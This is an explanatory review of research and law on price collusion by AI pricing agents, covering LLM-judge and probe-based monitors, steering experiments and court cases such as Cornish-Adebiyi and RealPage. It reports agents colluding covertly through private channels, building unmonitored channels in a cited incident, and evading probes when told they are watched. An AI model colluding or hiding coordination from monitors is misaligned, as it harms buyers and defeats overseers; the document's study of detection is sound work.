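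Mentioning price wars in the instructions does not raise prices with every model. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, put two copies of a small, 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in the same market for 300 periods. Their collusion index averaged 0.44 over 20 runs when the instructions told them to maximise profit, and 0.32 when the instructions also recommended cooperation and warned that undercutting could start a price war. The difference was within the margin of error.

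A firm's instructions to its agents are evidence, but what they show depends on the model. When the small DeepSeek agents were told to avoid collusion, their average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90, although their collusion index fell to 0.19 because they lost so many customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 obeyed the same instruction, and its average price fell from 1.55 to 1.47, the competitive level. That result counts against the paper's argument that reasoning agents tend to collude whatever firms tell them. The small DeepSeek model may have handled the longer instructions badly.

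### Sellers that can talk to each other

Agrawal and colleagues studied what happens when sellers can message each other. Five sellers and five buyers, all run by language models, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and in another ten it could not. The instructions did not suggest using the message channel to coordinate.

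A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's plans and notes and scored them from 1 (no coordination) to 4 (high coordination). The researchers withheld the messages from this judge to find out how much the reasoning alone would reveal. Scores were higher when sellers could talk, and their asking prices were higher and closer together. The effect on actual trades was much less clear:

| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit |
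|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the boss | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 |

The price intervals with and without messages overlap, and so do the profit intervals. Sellers who could talk earned less on average despite the higher price, which implies that they sold fewer lots and that any collusion was not very effective.

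Any price between $80 and $100 would match supply with demand in this market, because five sellers can each supply one lot per round and five buyers each want one. The researchers treat $90 as the competitive price, but it is only the price that splits the gain evenly between buyers and sellers. Even an average of $96 could come from sellers who bargain hard without coordinating.

Withholding the messages from the judge did not fully isolate the reasoning either, because the sellers' notes could describe the messages. One seller wrote that "Messaging among sellers confirms a unified front". Part of the rise in scores may therefore come from these descriptions.

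Agrawal and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by having it score 500 rounds ten times each. The scores agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95, where 1 is complete agreement. But the researchers did not compare the scores with human judgements, so the judge could have consistently mistaken patience for coordination.

The overseer in the table was another agent, which read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. If it gave the top score, the sellers received a warning and could send only five characters at a time from then on. Prices were lowest in this condition. The experiment cannot separate the effect of detection from the effects of the warning, the shorter messages, and the sellers' knowledge from the start that they were being monitored.

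The overseer made no visible difference once the chief executive sent a message threatening to shut down sellers that failed to keep healthy margins. The judge gave these sellers high coordination scores from the first round. But the threat gave each seller its own reason to refuse low offers, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that this could explain the high prices without collusion.

### What a judge finds in the reasoning

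The position paper and *Faithful yet Collusive* both conclude that regulators cannot rely on agents' written reasoning to detect collusion, but for nearly opposite reasons. In the position paper's experiments, the reasoning reveals almost nothing about how the agents behave, whereas in *Faithful yet Collusive* some of the most collusive agents describe their behaviour quite honestly.

The position paper gave each agent's reasoning to a language model and asked whether the agent was colluding. It recorded the probability that the judge's next word would be "Yes", and separately asked for a score from 1 to 10. With the 7-billion-parameter model as judge, the results were:

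| Agents' instructions | Collusion index | Probability of "Yes" | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 | 34% | 3.4 |
| Maximise profit, with advice to cooperate and a price-war warning | 0.32 | 36% | 3.8 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 0.61 | 42% | 6.4 |

The judge detected when agents had been instructed to collude, perhaps because agents tend to repeat their instructions as they reason. To test whether it could also detect collusion that nobody had instructed, the researchers changed the agents' behaviour without changing their instructions.

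They started with recorded games and, from each period, simulated ten possible continuations. This let them pick out 50 moments that led towards higher joint profit and 50 that led towards competition. For both sets, they averaged the model's internal activity while it was reasoning, and took the difference as a steering vector $v$. They then added a multiple of $v$ to the activity $h$ in one layer of the model as it wrote:

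$$h_{\text{steered}}=h+m\,v$$

A negative $m$ pushes the agents towards competition and a positive one towards collusion. The researchers showed the resulting text to seven judges, including Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B:

| Steering, $m$ | Collusion index | Probability of "Yes", 7B judge | Llama score out of 10 | GPT-OSS-120B score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.01 | 32% | 7.6 | 4.7 |
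| 0 | 0.44 | 34% | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| +50 | 0.78 | 34% | 3.2 | 2.7 |

The agents went from almost perfect competition to strong collusion while the 7B judge's answer barely changed. Across all seven judges, neither measure correlated significantly with steering. The paper presents this as evidence that the text and the prices come from separate processes inside the model.

However, the individual scores from two judges, Llama and GPT-OSS-120B, fell at every one of the six steps towards collusion. The text changed with the agents' behaviour, but these two judges scored the change in the wrong direction, and an auditor who trusted Llama would have investigated the competitive agents. The paper does not explain the reversed scores, but the judges may have mistaken ordinary competition for collusion. One phrase they took as a sign of collusion was "the best strategy is to match the competitor's price",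 which a competing seller might also write after a rival cuts its price.

Steering is also an artificial test, because it interferes with the model while it is generating text. It shows that prices can change a lot without the judges detecting it, but reasoning and behaviour may be more closely linked in unsteered agents.

### What faithful reasoning would prove

*Faithful yet Collusive* compared what its agents wrote with what they did, without intervening in their behavior. It ran nine models in the two-seller market, with 6 to 10 runs of 300 rounds each, and measured two kinds of faithfulness.

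To measure structural faithfulness, the researchers used a language model to list the causes and effects that an agent mentioned, such as its rival's price affecting its own sales. They then looked for the same links in the market data, mainly with Granger tests, which check whether past values of one quantity help to predict another. An agent scores 1 if its stated links match the measured ones exactly.

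The second measure compares the intent expressed in an agent's reasoning with its prices. The researchers used keywords to label the reasoning in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They labelled the agent's price competitive if it was more than a small tolerance below the rival's previous price, cooperative if it was more than that tolerance above it, and neutral otherwise. The measure is the divergence between the proportions of each label in the reasoning and in the prices. It is 0 when the proportions are the same and 1 when they do not overlap at all.

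| Model | Collusion index | Structural faithfulness | Intent divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The index values in this table are probably too high. The paper's appendix gives competitive and monopoly profits of 0.183 and 0.316 for this market, but the correct values are 0.223 and 0.337. If the researchers calculated the index from the appendix figures, correcting them would lower Sonnet's index to about 0.79, GPT-5's to 0.30 and Haiku's to 0.08. The ranking of the models would stay the same.

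Across the nine models, structural faithfulness had no significant correlation with the collusion index (−0.30, p = 0.43). But with so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Sonnet's low structural score may result from successful collusion. In one example with three sellers, Sonnet agents reached a price near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. When prices hardly move, a Granger test can barely detect whether one seller's prices predict another's. An agent could truthfully write that it is watching its rivals and would respond to a price cut, and still look unfaithful because no seller cuts its price.

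The structural measure also leaves out the most relevant statements, the kinds that Fish and her co-authors linked to high prices. The language model that listed causes and effects could record a fear of price wars or a long-term cooperative strategy, but the final comparison dropped both because neither appears in the market data.

The intent measure has a similar weakness. Two agents that both hold the monopoly price would count as neutral, since neither prices above the other. The measure also compares proportions over the whole run, so an agent that wrote about cooperation in one half of the rounds and priced cooperatively in the other half would get a perfect score.

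### Where the two papers disagree

The models' wording in *Faithful yet Collusive* is fairly encouraging for monitoring. The collusive Claude models stated their cooperative intent openly, and the paper acknowledges that a regulator could identify coordination from their reasoning alone. The six open-source models never used cooperative language, and most of them priced below the competitive level. *Faithful yet Collusive* did not test a monitor, so it does not report what share of collusive runs a reader of the reasoning would catch, or what share of competitive runs the reader would wrongly flag.

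The main dispute is whether agents' text shows any sign of coordination. The position paper's evidence that it does not comes mostly from one small model under steering, while the evidence that it sometimes does comes from larger commercial models and a key-word search. Nobody has yet had the same judges read both sets of reasoning, so the difference could come from the models, the steering or the methods used to read the text.

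An auditor can treat a plan to keep prices up as useful evidence of collusion, especially if the agent's prices follow it. Reasoning that never mentions cooperation is only weak evidence that an agent isn't colluding, because steering moved prices a long way without alerting the judges.

### Reading messages and actions together

An auditor who sees both agents' messages and their actions can check one against the other. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for doing this when agents are supposed to work as a team. Its tests involve moving hospital patients, assigning software jobs and scheduling meetings, so there are no prices. Each task has a known scoring rule, so an auditor can calculate the team's best possible score.

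Overall regret is the gap between the best total score and the score the team achieved. Each agent $i$ also has its own regret, the amount by which it could have raised its own reward $r_i$ by changing its action $x_i$ while the others kept theirs:

$$\delta_i=\max_{x'_i}\,r_i(x'_i,x_{-i})-r_i(x_i,x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's actions. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. Suppose two agents in a coalition could each have gained 1 point by acting differently, while three outsiders could have gained 4, 3 and 2. The average regret is 3 outside the coalition and 1 inside it, so the coalition advantage is 2.

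A coalition within a team takes the good options and leaves the worse ones to its colleagues, so the warning sign here is low regret, rather than high regret as in the audit of a seller's pricing log.

The researchers tested for unprompted collusion by giving two agents a private channel and otherwise ordinary instructions. They compared the results with a control group in which all agents used one public channel. GPT-5.4 scored the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. In another version, the researchers instructed the two agents to maximise their combined reward.

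| Among 19 models | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 | 15 |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 2 | 15 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a private channel, usually without revealing it in their messages. The count of 11 is weak support for this. If the channel made no difference, each model would be about as likely to show a rise as a fall, and at least 11 of 19 would show a rise about one time in three. The count of 15 in the other version is stronger evidence, since at least 15 would show a rise about 1% of the time under the same assumption.

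A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy. In one example, an agent with ordinary instructions told its partner which job it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicating work. The pair could gain from such planning without meaning to harm anyone.

The models whose coalitions gained the most were not the ones whose messages looked most suspicious. The correlation between the two measures was slightly negative in both versions (−0.24 and −0.14). Either measure alone would therefore miss cases that the other catches:

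| | Messages look collusive | Messages look innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition gains | Direct collusion | Hidden collusion |
| Coalition does not gain | Attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper" | No sign of collusion |

Collusion on paper happens when agents plan to collude but fail to carry out the plan. In the hospital task, some coalitions consisted only of agents from individual departments. These agents had few choices that could help them, and they often did poorly when instructed to benefit themselves without lowering the team's total. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies were much more successful with the same instructions. The team's overall regret stayed in the same range as with honest agents, so an auditor watching only the team's total would not have noticed the collusion.

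The method needs a list of suspected members and a scoring rule that everyone is supposed to follow. In a market, the auditor usually does not know who belongs to the cartel, and there is no such rule because sellers have no shared goal to betray. The method's comparison of words with actions would still apply. If several sellers' messages describe a plan to hold a price, the auditor can check whether their prices followed it.

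Monitoring agents' messages requires knowing which channels they use. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) cite a recent security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents built their own unmonitored channels and used them to coordinate attacks. A monitor that read only the official channel would have missed those messages.

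### Probes on internal activity

As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that estimates something from those numbers, such as whether the model is being deceptive. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

$$s=w\cdot h+b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Earlier researchers used probes to detect deception by a single model. Rose and colleagues extended this to groups of agents, where the auditor does not know which agents, if any, are working together.

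Among $n$ agents there are $2^n-n-1$ possible groups of two or more, which is 11 for four agents and 1,013 for ten. One way to deal with this is to test every group and keep the strongest result:

$$\Lambda=\max_G\frac{p_G(\text{scores})}{p_0(\text{scores})}$$

The numerator is the likelihood of the observed probe scores if group $G$ is colluding, and the denominator is their likelihood if nobody is. When these likelihoods depend on unknown quantities, the test uses the values that fit best, which makes it a generalised likelihood-ratio test.

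Suppose honest agents' scores average 0 and colluding agents' scores average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1 and independent of each other. Four agents score 2.2, 1.9, 0.1 and −0.3. These scores are about 67 times as likely if only the first two agents are colluding as if none are. If the auditor assumed that all four were colluding, the ratio would be 0.8, which is slight evidence against collusion.

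Another option is to average the ratio over all 11 groups, which gives 8 in this example. The two results need different cut-offs, because the highest of many ratios is often large by chance. Which method detects more depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each one's activations reveal it. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and no test was best throughout their experiments.

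### The test on unfamiliar tasks

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test whether probes trained on one kind of collusion can detect another. The probes are trained on 50 committee discussions across 17 subject areas, and agents are instructed to collude in some of the discussions. One set of test tasks includes sabotaged code reviews and slanted news coverage. Another is a blackjack game in which colluding players share information about the cards through public signals.

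The researchers tested several ways of combining the probe scores on four open-weight models. In the blackjack game, the best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, even though the probes had been trained only on committee discussions. Language models that read the transcripts could tell collusive games from honest ones only if they had first seen examples of the signalling. When Claude Sonnet was given examples of the probes' training data instead, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive games.

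The blackjack figures are for the method that scored best on each model. No method was best throughout, so an auditor, who has to choose one before knowing the answers, could easily get a lower score.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many collusive cases when its cut-off is fixed. Rose and colleagues describe a follow-up study by Das and others in which colluding agents were told that someone was monitoring them. The probes still ranked collusive cases above honest ones about as well as before, but with a fixed cut-off they sometimes caught far fewer collusive cases. This can happen if all the scores fall by a similar amount, which keeps their order the same but leaves fewer above the cut-off.

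In the training discussions, agents colluded because their instructions told them to, so a probe could do well by recognising that an agent has a hidden assignment, without detecting coordination itself. Such a probe might miss an agent that drifts into collusion while trying to maximise profit, because that agent has no hidden assignment.

Rose and colleagues therefore also tested their detectors in environments built by other researchers, where collusion emerged without instructions. In one of them, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor searching the transcripts for an explicit plan would have missed the other 227. The probes detected only some of the emergent collusion, and the researchers conclude that probes fitted to instructed collusion may not fully capture the emergent kind.

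### Learning what neutral communication looks like

An auditor can look for collusion without collecting examples of it by modelling ordinary communication and flagging departures, much as anomaly detectors do with public prices. For internal activity, the auditor would record the agents' activations during neutral exchanges and measure how far later activations differ from them. A monitor fitted on agents that share a model might do worse when the models differ, and competing firms may well choose models from different companies.

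Training a monitor without collusive examples would remove one source of bias, since it would not learn a particular style of cartel. But an instruction to collude is itself a departure from neutral communication, so a test on instructed agents could overstate how well the monitor detects collusion that emerges without instruction. A monitor trained only on routine bidding might also flag harmless events, such as a supply shortage or a new product, as just as unusual as a conspiracy. Its false-positive rate in a real market would depend on how much ordinary variety the neutral examples contained.

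### Access and labels

Internal monitoring requires access that an auditor of competing firms will seldom have. NARCBench uses open-weight models, which anyone can run and inspect. A seller that rents a closed model usually receives only text, so the auditor would need help from the company that runs the model. The auditor would also need probe scores from every seller to calculate a group statistic for the whole market. Each model would need its own probe, because the same activation position means different things in different models. These methods are more practical where one operator runs all the agents, as a marketplace or a shared pricing vendor might.

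The shortage of realistic examples may be harder to solve. Training a probe on emergent collusion requires examples correctly labelled as collusive, but agents that collude tacitly provide no instruction or confession to label them by. The position paper avoided the need for such evidence by choosing examples according to whether the agents' joint profit later rose. This method would also count a seller that overprices by mistake as collusive, if the mistake raised the sellers' profits.

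## What false alarms cost, and what a flag can prove

If most markets are competitive, even an accurate detector can flag more competitive markets than collusive ones. Suppose an authority screens 1,000 markets, 20 of them collusive, and its screen correctly classifies 84% of each kind, the accuracy Huber and Imhof reported for Swiss tenders. The screen flags about 17 of the 20 collusive markets and 157 of the 980 competitive ones, so about nine out of ten flags are false alarms.

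### Combining screens

Odds make it easier to see what further evidence adds. Before the screening, the odds of collusion in any one market are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies them by the screen's power divided by its false-positive rate:

$$\text{odds after a flag}=\frac{1}{49}\times\frac{0.84}{0.16}=0.107$$

Odds of 0.107 to 1 equal a probability of 9.7%. A flag from a second screen of the same accuracy multiplies the odds by another 5.25 if the two screens' errors are independent, which raises the probability to 36%.

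| Screens that must all flag the market | Collusive markets flagged, of 20 | Competitive markets flagged, of 980 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 157 | 10% |
| 2 | 14 | 25 | 36% |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 75% |

Independence means that the second screen is no more likely to flag an honest market if the first one already has. Screens that use the same bids are rarely independent. For example, owning an asphalt plant near the site can make an honest builder look suspicious on both the relative distance and the skewness.

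If the second screen flags half of the competitive markets that the first one flagged and 90% of the collusive ones, the authority is left with 15 collusive markets and 78 competitive ones, a precision of only 16%. Huber and Imhof's screens seem to overlap a lot, since removing the two most important ones hardly changed the accuracy of the rest.

Using different data helps only if the errors also have different causes. Even without colluding, firms that own the only asphalt plants in a district may both submit odd-looking bids and form a tight group in a co-bidding graph. Their ownership of the plants is much less likely to make an invoice or a former employee's account misleading.

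The assumed 2% base rate is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many cartels escape detection. An authority could try to estimate it from the share of markets $f$ that its screen flags:

$$\text{base rate}=\frac{f-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{power}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

In the example, $f$ is 17.4% and the formula gives 2%. But if the authority believes the false-positive rate is 16% when it is actually 17%, the screen flags 18.3% of markets and the authority estimates a base rate of 3.4%, which overstates the number of cartels by about 70%.

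### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Let $F$ be the cost of investigating an honest market and $L$ the cost of leaving a collusive one alone. For $N$ markets with base rate $\pi$, the expected cost of a screen's errors is

$$N\big[\pi\,(1-\text{power})\,L+(1-\pi)\,(\text{false-positive rate})\,F\big]$$

Investigating a market with a probability $p$ of collusion is worthwhile if $pL$ exceeds $(1-p)F$, which means

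$$p>\frac{F}{F+L}$$

The formula assumes that an investigation always ends a cartel, and it leaves out the cost of that investigation. If a missed cartel costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so a flag with 10% precision is enough. If the ratio is only five, the threshold rises to 17% and the authority should wait for better evidence.

The table gives the total cost of errors in the 1,000 markets, in units of $F$:

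| Whom the authority investigates | $L=5F$ | $L=20F$ | $L=100F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Markets flagged by one screen | 173 | 221 | 477 |
| Markets flagged by two independent screens | 55 | 143 | 614 |
| Every market | 980 | 980 | 980 |

Acting on a single screen is worse than doing nothing at the lowest cost ratio. At the highest ratio, requiring two flags is a mistake because the extra cartels it misses cost more than the investigations it avoids.

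An authority can also apply a different threshold at each stage. A 10% chance of collusion may easily justify reading public data for another week, since that places no burden on the seller, but a dawn raid on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

### Who pays for a false alarm

A firm under investigation has to pay lawyers, hand over documents and take staff away from their work. It may also lose customers or investors if the investigation becomes public, even if the authority later closes the case.

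False alarms also use up an authority's budget. An authority that can afford 20 full investigations a year will find about two cartels if it picks at random from the 174 markets that one screen flagged, and about seven if it picks at random from the 39 that two independent screens flagged.

Buyers lose if firms give up useful pricing software. Its possible benefits, according to the CMA, include lower costs for businesses, lower barriers to entry and prices that respond faster to supply and demand. In Calder-Wang and Kim's rental data, landlords who used the software charged less than other landlords during the 2009 downturn, so a landlord who avoided it for fear of an investigation might have been slower to cut rents.

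Honest sellers might also compete less hard in order to look normal. Suppose an efficient builder would bid 100 for a contract, and its rivals bid 115, 118 and 121. The gap between its bid and the losing bids gives a relative distance of 5, above the old Swiss cut-off of 1. If the builder knows its rivals' usual bids, it can avoid this flag by bidding 112, and the buyer then pays 12% more because of the screen.

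### What a missed cartel costs

In the frozen perch case, the military had been paying about 19% more than it did after the conspiracy collapsed. This is one case that prosecutors found, and undetected cartels may overcharge by more or less. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate for rental software is much lower, at about 1.4% of the average rent.

The threshold depends heavily on the size of the overcharge. Suppose buyers in a market spend $10 million a year, and investigating an honest market costs everyone involved a total of $200,000. Five years of collusion at the perch overcharge would cost buyers about $8 million, so the threshold would be 2.4%. At the rental overcharge, they would lose about $0.7 million and the threshold would be 22%. A flag with 10% precision would therefore justify an investigation at the perch overcharge but not at the rental overcharge.

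A shared vendor changes this calculation, because one investigation can cover all its clients. The rental overcharge is small for each apartment but adds up to more than $1 billion a year.

Overcharges also understate the harm, because they leave out people who stop buying. In the two-seller logit market, moving from competitive to monopoly prices costs buyers 0.39 per potential customer but earns the two sellers together only 0.23 more, so 0.16 is lost to everyone. An authority that counts only efficiency would use 0.16 as the harm, while one that protects buyers would use 0.39 and accept more false alarms.

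### Why published accuracy overstates field performance

Researchers often test classifiers on samples with roughly equal numbers of collusive and competitive tenders. Just over half of Huber and Imhof's tenders were collusive, so a classifier that is right 84% of the time has a precision of about 85% on their sample. If 2% of tenders were collusive, its precision would be 10%, even though its accuracy on each kind of tender would not change.

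The probability that a classifier reports needs the same correction. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of collusive and non-collusive markets, a score of 50% means the evidence is neutral. In a population where 2% of markets are collusive, a market with that score still has a 2% chance of being collusive. It would need a score of 98% for the real chance to reach 50%.

Training only on cartels that somebody caught also makes a classifier look more accurate than it is. Suppose half of the 20 cartels in the example resemble past cases, and the screen catches 84% of those but only 40% of the others. It then catches about 12 cartels instead of 17, and its precision falls to about 7%. A test on past cases would not reveal this drop, because the unfamiliar cartels are missing from the data.

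Performance can fall further in a new market. If 2% of tenders were collusive, only 5% of flags would be correct at the error rates of Imhof and colleagues' graph model in Finland. On the Ohio milk data, the model flagged competitive tenders slightly more often than collusive ones, so a flag would lower the probability of collusion from 2% to 1.6%.

These error rates describe single tenders, but an authority usually has to judge a whole market. If errors were independent between tenders, 50 tenders would be enough to settle most cases, because the screen would flag about 42 of them in a rigged market and about 8 in an honest one. But a nearby asphalt plant affects every tender in its district, so it can cause the same false alarm many times. Honest pricing agents may also behave alike for long periods, as the correlated bidders on Ethereum did.

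### How authorities use a flag

The CMA says it screens for algorithmic collusion and uses machine learning and AI agents in its screening, including to look for bid rigging in public procurement. It treats the results as part of the wider evidence, not as a substitute for legal and economic analysis. It gives no error rates for its screens.

It also collects evidence from people. It offers informants up to £250,000, and firms can now apply for leniency if they have exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. An informant's report is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as a price screen, so it adds much more than another statistic from the same prices. But if pricing agents have learned to coordinate on their own, there may be no employee who knows about it.

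According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), US Justice Department official Daniel Glad advised companies to know what data enter their pricing tools and where the output goes. He also urged firms that find possible misconduct to apply for leniency before finishing their own investigation.

Much current enforcement concerns information sharing rather than high prices alone. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the CMA opened an investigation in February 2026 into hotel chains suspected of sharing information through a data provider. The acting head of the European Commission's competition department described a "large-scale exercise underway" on pricing algorithms.

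### What American courts require

The limits of price evidence are clear in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided on 29 July 2026. Hotel guests had sued several Atlantic City casino-hotels and Cendyn, whose Rainmaker software recommends room rates. They alleged that the hotels gave Rainmaker current, non-public prices and occupancy data, and accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. A district court dismissed the case because it saw no plausible agreement among the hotels, but the Third Circuit disagreed and allowed the case to continue.

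Section 1 of the Sherman Act still required an agreement, but the plaintiffs could rely on circumstantial evidence. They had to allege parallel conduct and further circumstances that courts call plus factors. The Third Circuit names three kinds: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational for a firm in a competitive market, and evidence implying a traditional conspiracy.

Statistical tests can help with some of this. A screen can show parallel prices, and a regret audit can measure how much profit a seller gives up by not undercutting. But the court explains that in a market with few sellers, evidence of a motive and of acts against a firm's own interest may show only that rivals watch and react to each other, not that they agreed.

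The price evidence in the complaint was simple. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. One defendant, Hard Rock, did not fit the pattern, because its prices had no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose. These comparisons do not separate coordination from changes in costs or demand, so they would not be enough for a conduct test.

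The court gave more weight to the fact that casino-hotels also earn money when their guests gamble. Gambling profit lowers the competitive price of a room because it has the same effect as a lower room cost. In the logit market, an extra profit of 0.30 per customer lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to about 1.19. A hotel with empty rooms would therefore have a strong reason to cut its rates, and the judges could think of no explanation except collusion for why the hotels did not.

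Another possible explanation is that guests were gambling less on each visit, which would have given even a hotel acting alone less reason to discount its rooms. The official reports that the court cites show gambling falling from about 72% of industry revenue in 2017 to 55% in 2019. Higher room rates could equally have caused that fall, so the hotels' own accounts would be better evidence.

The plaintiffs also alleged facts that no price screen could detect. A former Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". Staff needed special permission to override a recommended rate, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it overrode the recommendations. According to the complaint, each hotel knew that its competitors were supplying the same kind of confidential data.

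The hotels pointed out that they had adopted the software at different times over 14 years and could still reject its prices. The court replied that the alleged conspiracy lay in their continued use of the software, not in when each hotel adopted it. It added that a price can be fixed even if the conspirators sometimes depart from it.

The International Center for Law & Economics warned the court that its reasoning could make it illegal for petrol stations to use the same spreadsheet formula. The judges took the concern seriously but thought the complaint described a different situation, in which a hub combined competitors' private data and recommended prices to most of the market.

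At this stage, a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and asks whether they make an agreement plausible, so the ruling does not establish that the hotels colluded. The Third Circuit made no finding about how Rainmaker works and noted that the plaintiffs will later face a higher burden. Because plausibility is not a "probability requirement", a court would not base its decision to let a case proceed directly on a precision of 10% or 36%.

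### The line at pooled data

In 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a similar complaint about Las Vegas hotels that used Cendyn's software, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the different outcomes to the facts alleged, not to different legal standards. Mayer Brown concludes from the two rulings that claims survive if the software pools competitors' non-public data and fail if it uses each client's data separately.

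Not all lawyers find the Third Circuit's approach predictable. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* argues that the judges relied partly on general observations about algorithms that were not in the complaint. If other courts do the same, plaintiffs would not need to allege as much.

Economic evidence of joint pricing may not be limited to products that pool data either. Calder-Wang and Kim's conduct test favoured joint pricing among users of LRO, the RealPage product that depends less on confidential data. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says that landlords enter data into LRO by hand, and that these data have sometimes included sensitive non-public information. An investigator would have to examine what each landlord entered before concluding that LRO users reached joint prices without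 sharing information.

### What the RealPage settlement settled

The federal case against RealPage ended without a trial. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage accepted restrictions on its software but made no admission, and the judgment is not evidence on any disputed issue. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

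| Practice | Main restriction |
|---|---|
| Using competitors' non-public data to recommend a rent | RealPage must stop, apart from narrow exceptions |
| Training models on those data | The data must be at least 12 months old and not come from active leases |
| Learning local patterns from those data | Three existing models can distinguish states but nothing smaller; other models must be nationwide |
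| Limiting how far a recommended rent can rise or fall in a day | The limits must be symmetrical, and the user must set them |
| Discouraging users from rejecting a recommendation | RealPage must stop |

The Justice Department chose these terms to fit the industry. It notes, for example, that 12 months is the most common lease length and that only about 7% of leases are longer.

The rule on symmetrical limits addresses a way software can raise prices without sellers reacting to each other. Suppose the best rent for an apartment alternates each day between $1,000 and $1,050, and the software lets its recommendation rise by 5% a day but fall by only 2%. The recommended rent will then alternate between $1,029 and $1,050, averaging about $1,040 instead of $1,025, even if no competitor uses the software.

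A monitor can check most of these terms from code and data records, without estimating a competitive rent. It is less clear how much the terms will lower rents. A model trained on year-old data from many landlords might still learn how few tenants leave when all the landlords raise rents together. The limits on geographic detail should make that harder to learn, because tenants choose between buildings in the same city.

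Renters also sued landlords directly. Dozens of landlords agreed to pay about $360 million, and a judge gave final approval in October 2026, according to *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026). The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the notice from the renters' lawyers (Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld, 2026) says the court has not decided who is right. RealPage is not part of these settlements, and Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that the case against it continues.

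The settlement amount is weak evidence of how much renters lost. The settlements cover leases from October 2018 to November 2025. If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $1.26 billion a year held throughout that period, the payment would be about 4% of renters' total loss, though their estimate includes landlords outside the settlements. Settling also doesn't prove guilt. An innocent firm that expects to spend $50 million on its defence and sees a 10% chance of losing $1 billion would save money, on average, by settling for less than $150 million.

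Mayer Brown counts at least 12 states that have opened enforcement actions on algorithmic pricing or passed legislation. Morrison Foerster reports that a federal court allowed a group of state attorneys general to continue their claims against RealPage and three landlords. If a state law bans a particular use of competitors' data, an investigator can look for that use in the software's records without proving that the sellers agreed on prices.

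### Should tacit collusion by software be illegal without an agreement?

People who favour a broader rule start from the harm to buyers, which is the same whether or not the sellers communicated. Economic Liberties' *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot* (2026) argues that firms should not be able to use algorithms for conduct that would be illegal if executives did it. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission whom the Third Circuit quotes, similarly reasoned that if a "guy named Bob" may not collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

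Both comparisons work best for a shared vendor, where each firm knowingly gives information to the same adviser. They are less helpful when each firm runs its own pricing agent on public prices, because no adviser connects the firms and each may have told its software only to maximise profit. Harrington argues that an investigator can examine an agent's strategy directly, unlike a manager's, and this is a better reason for extending the law to such firms.

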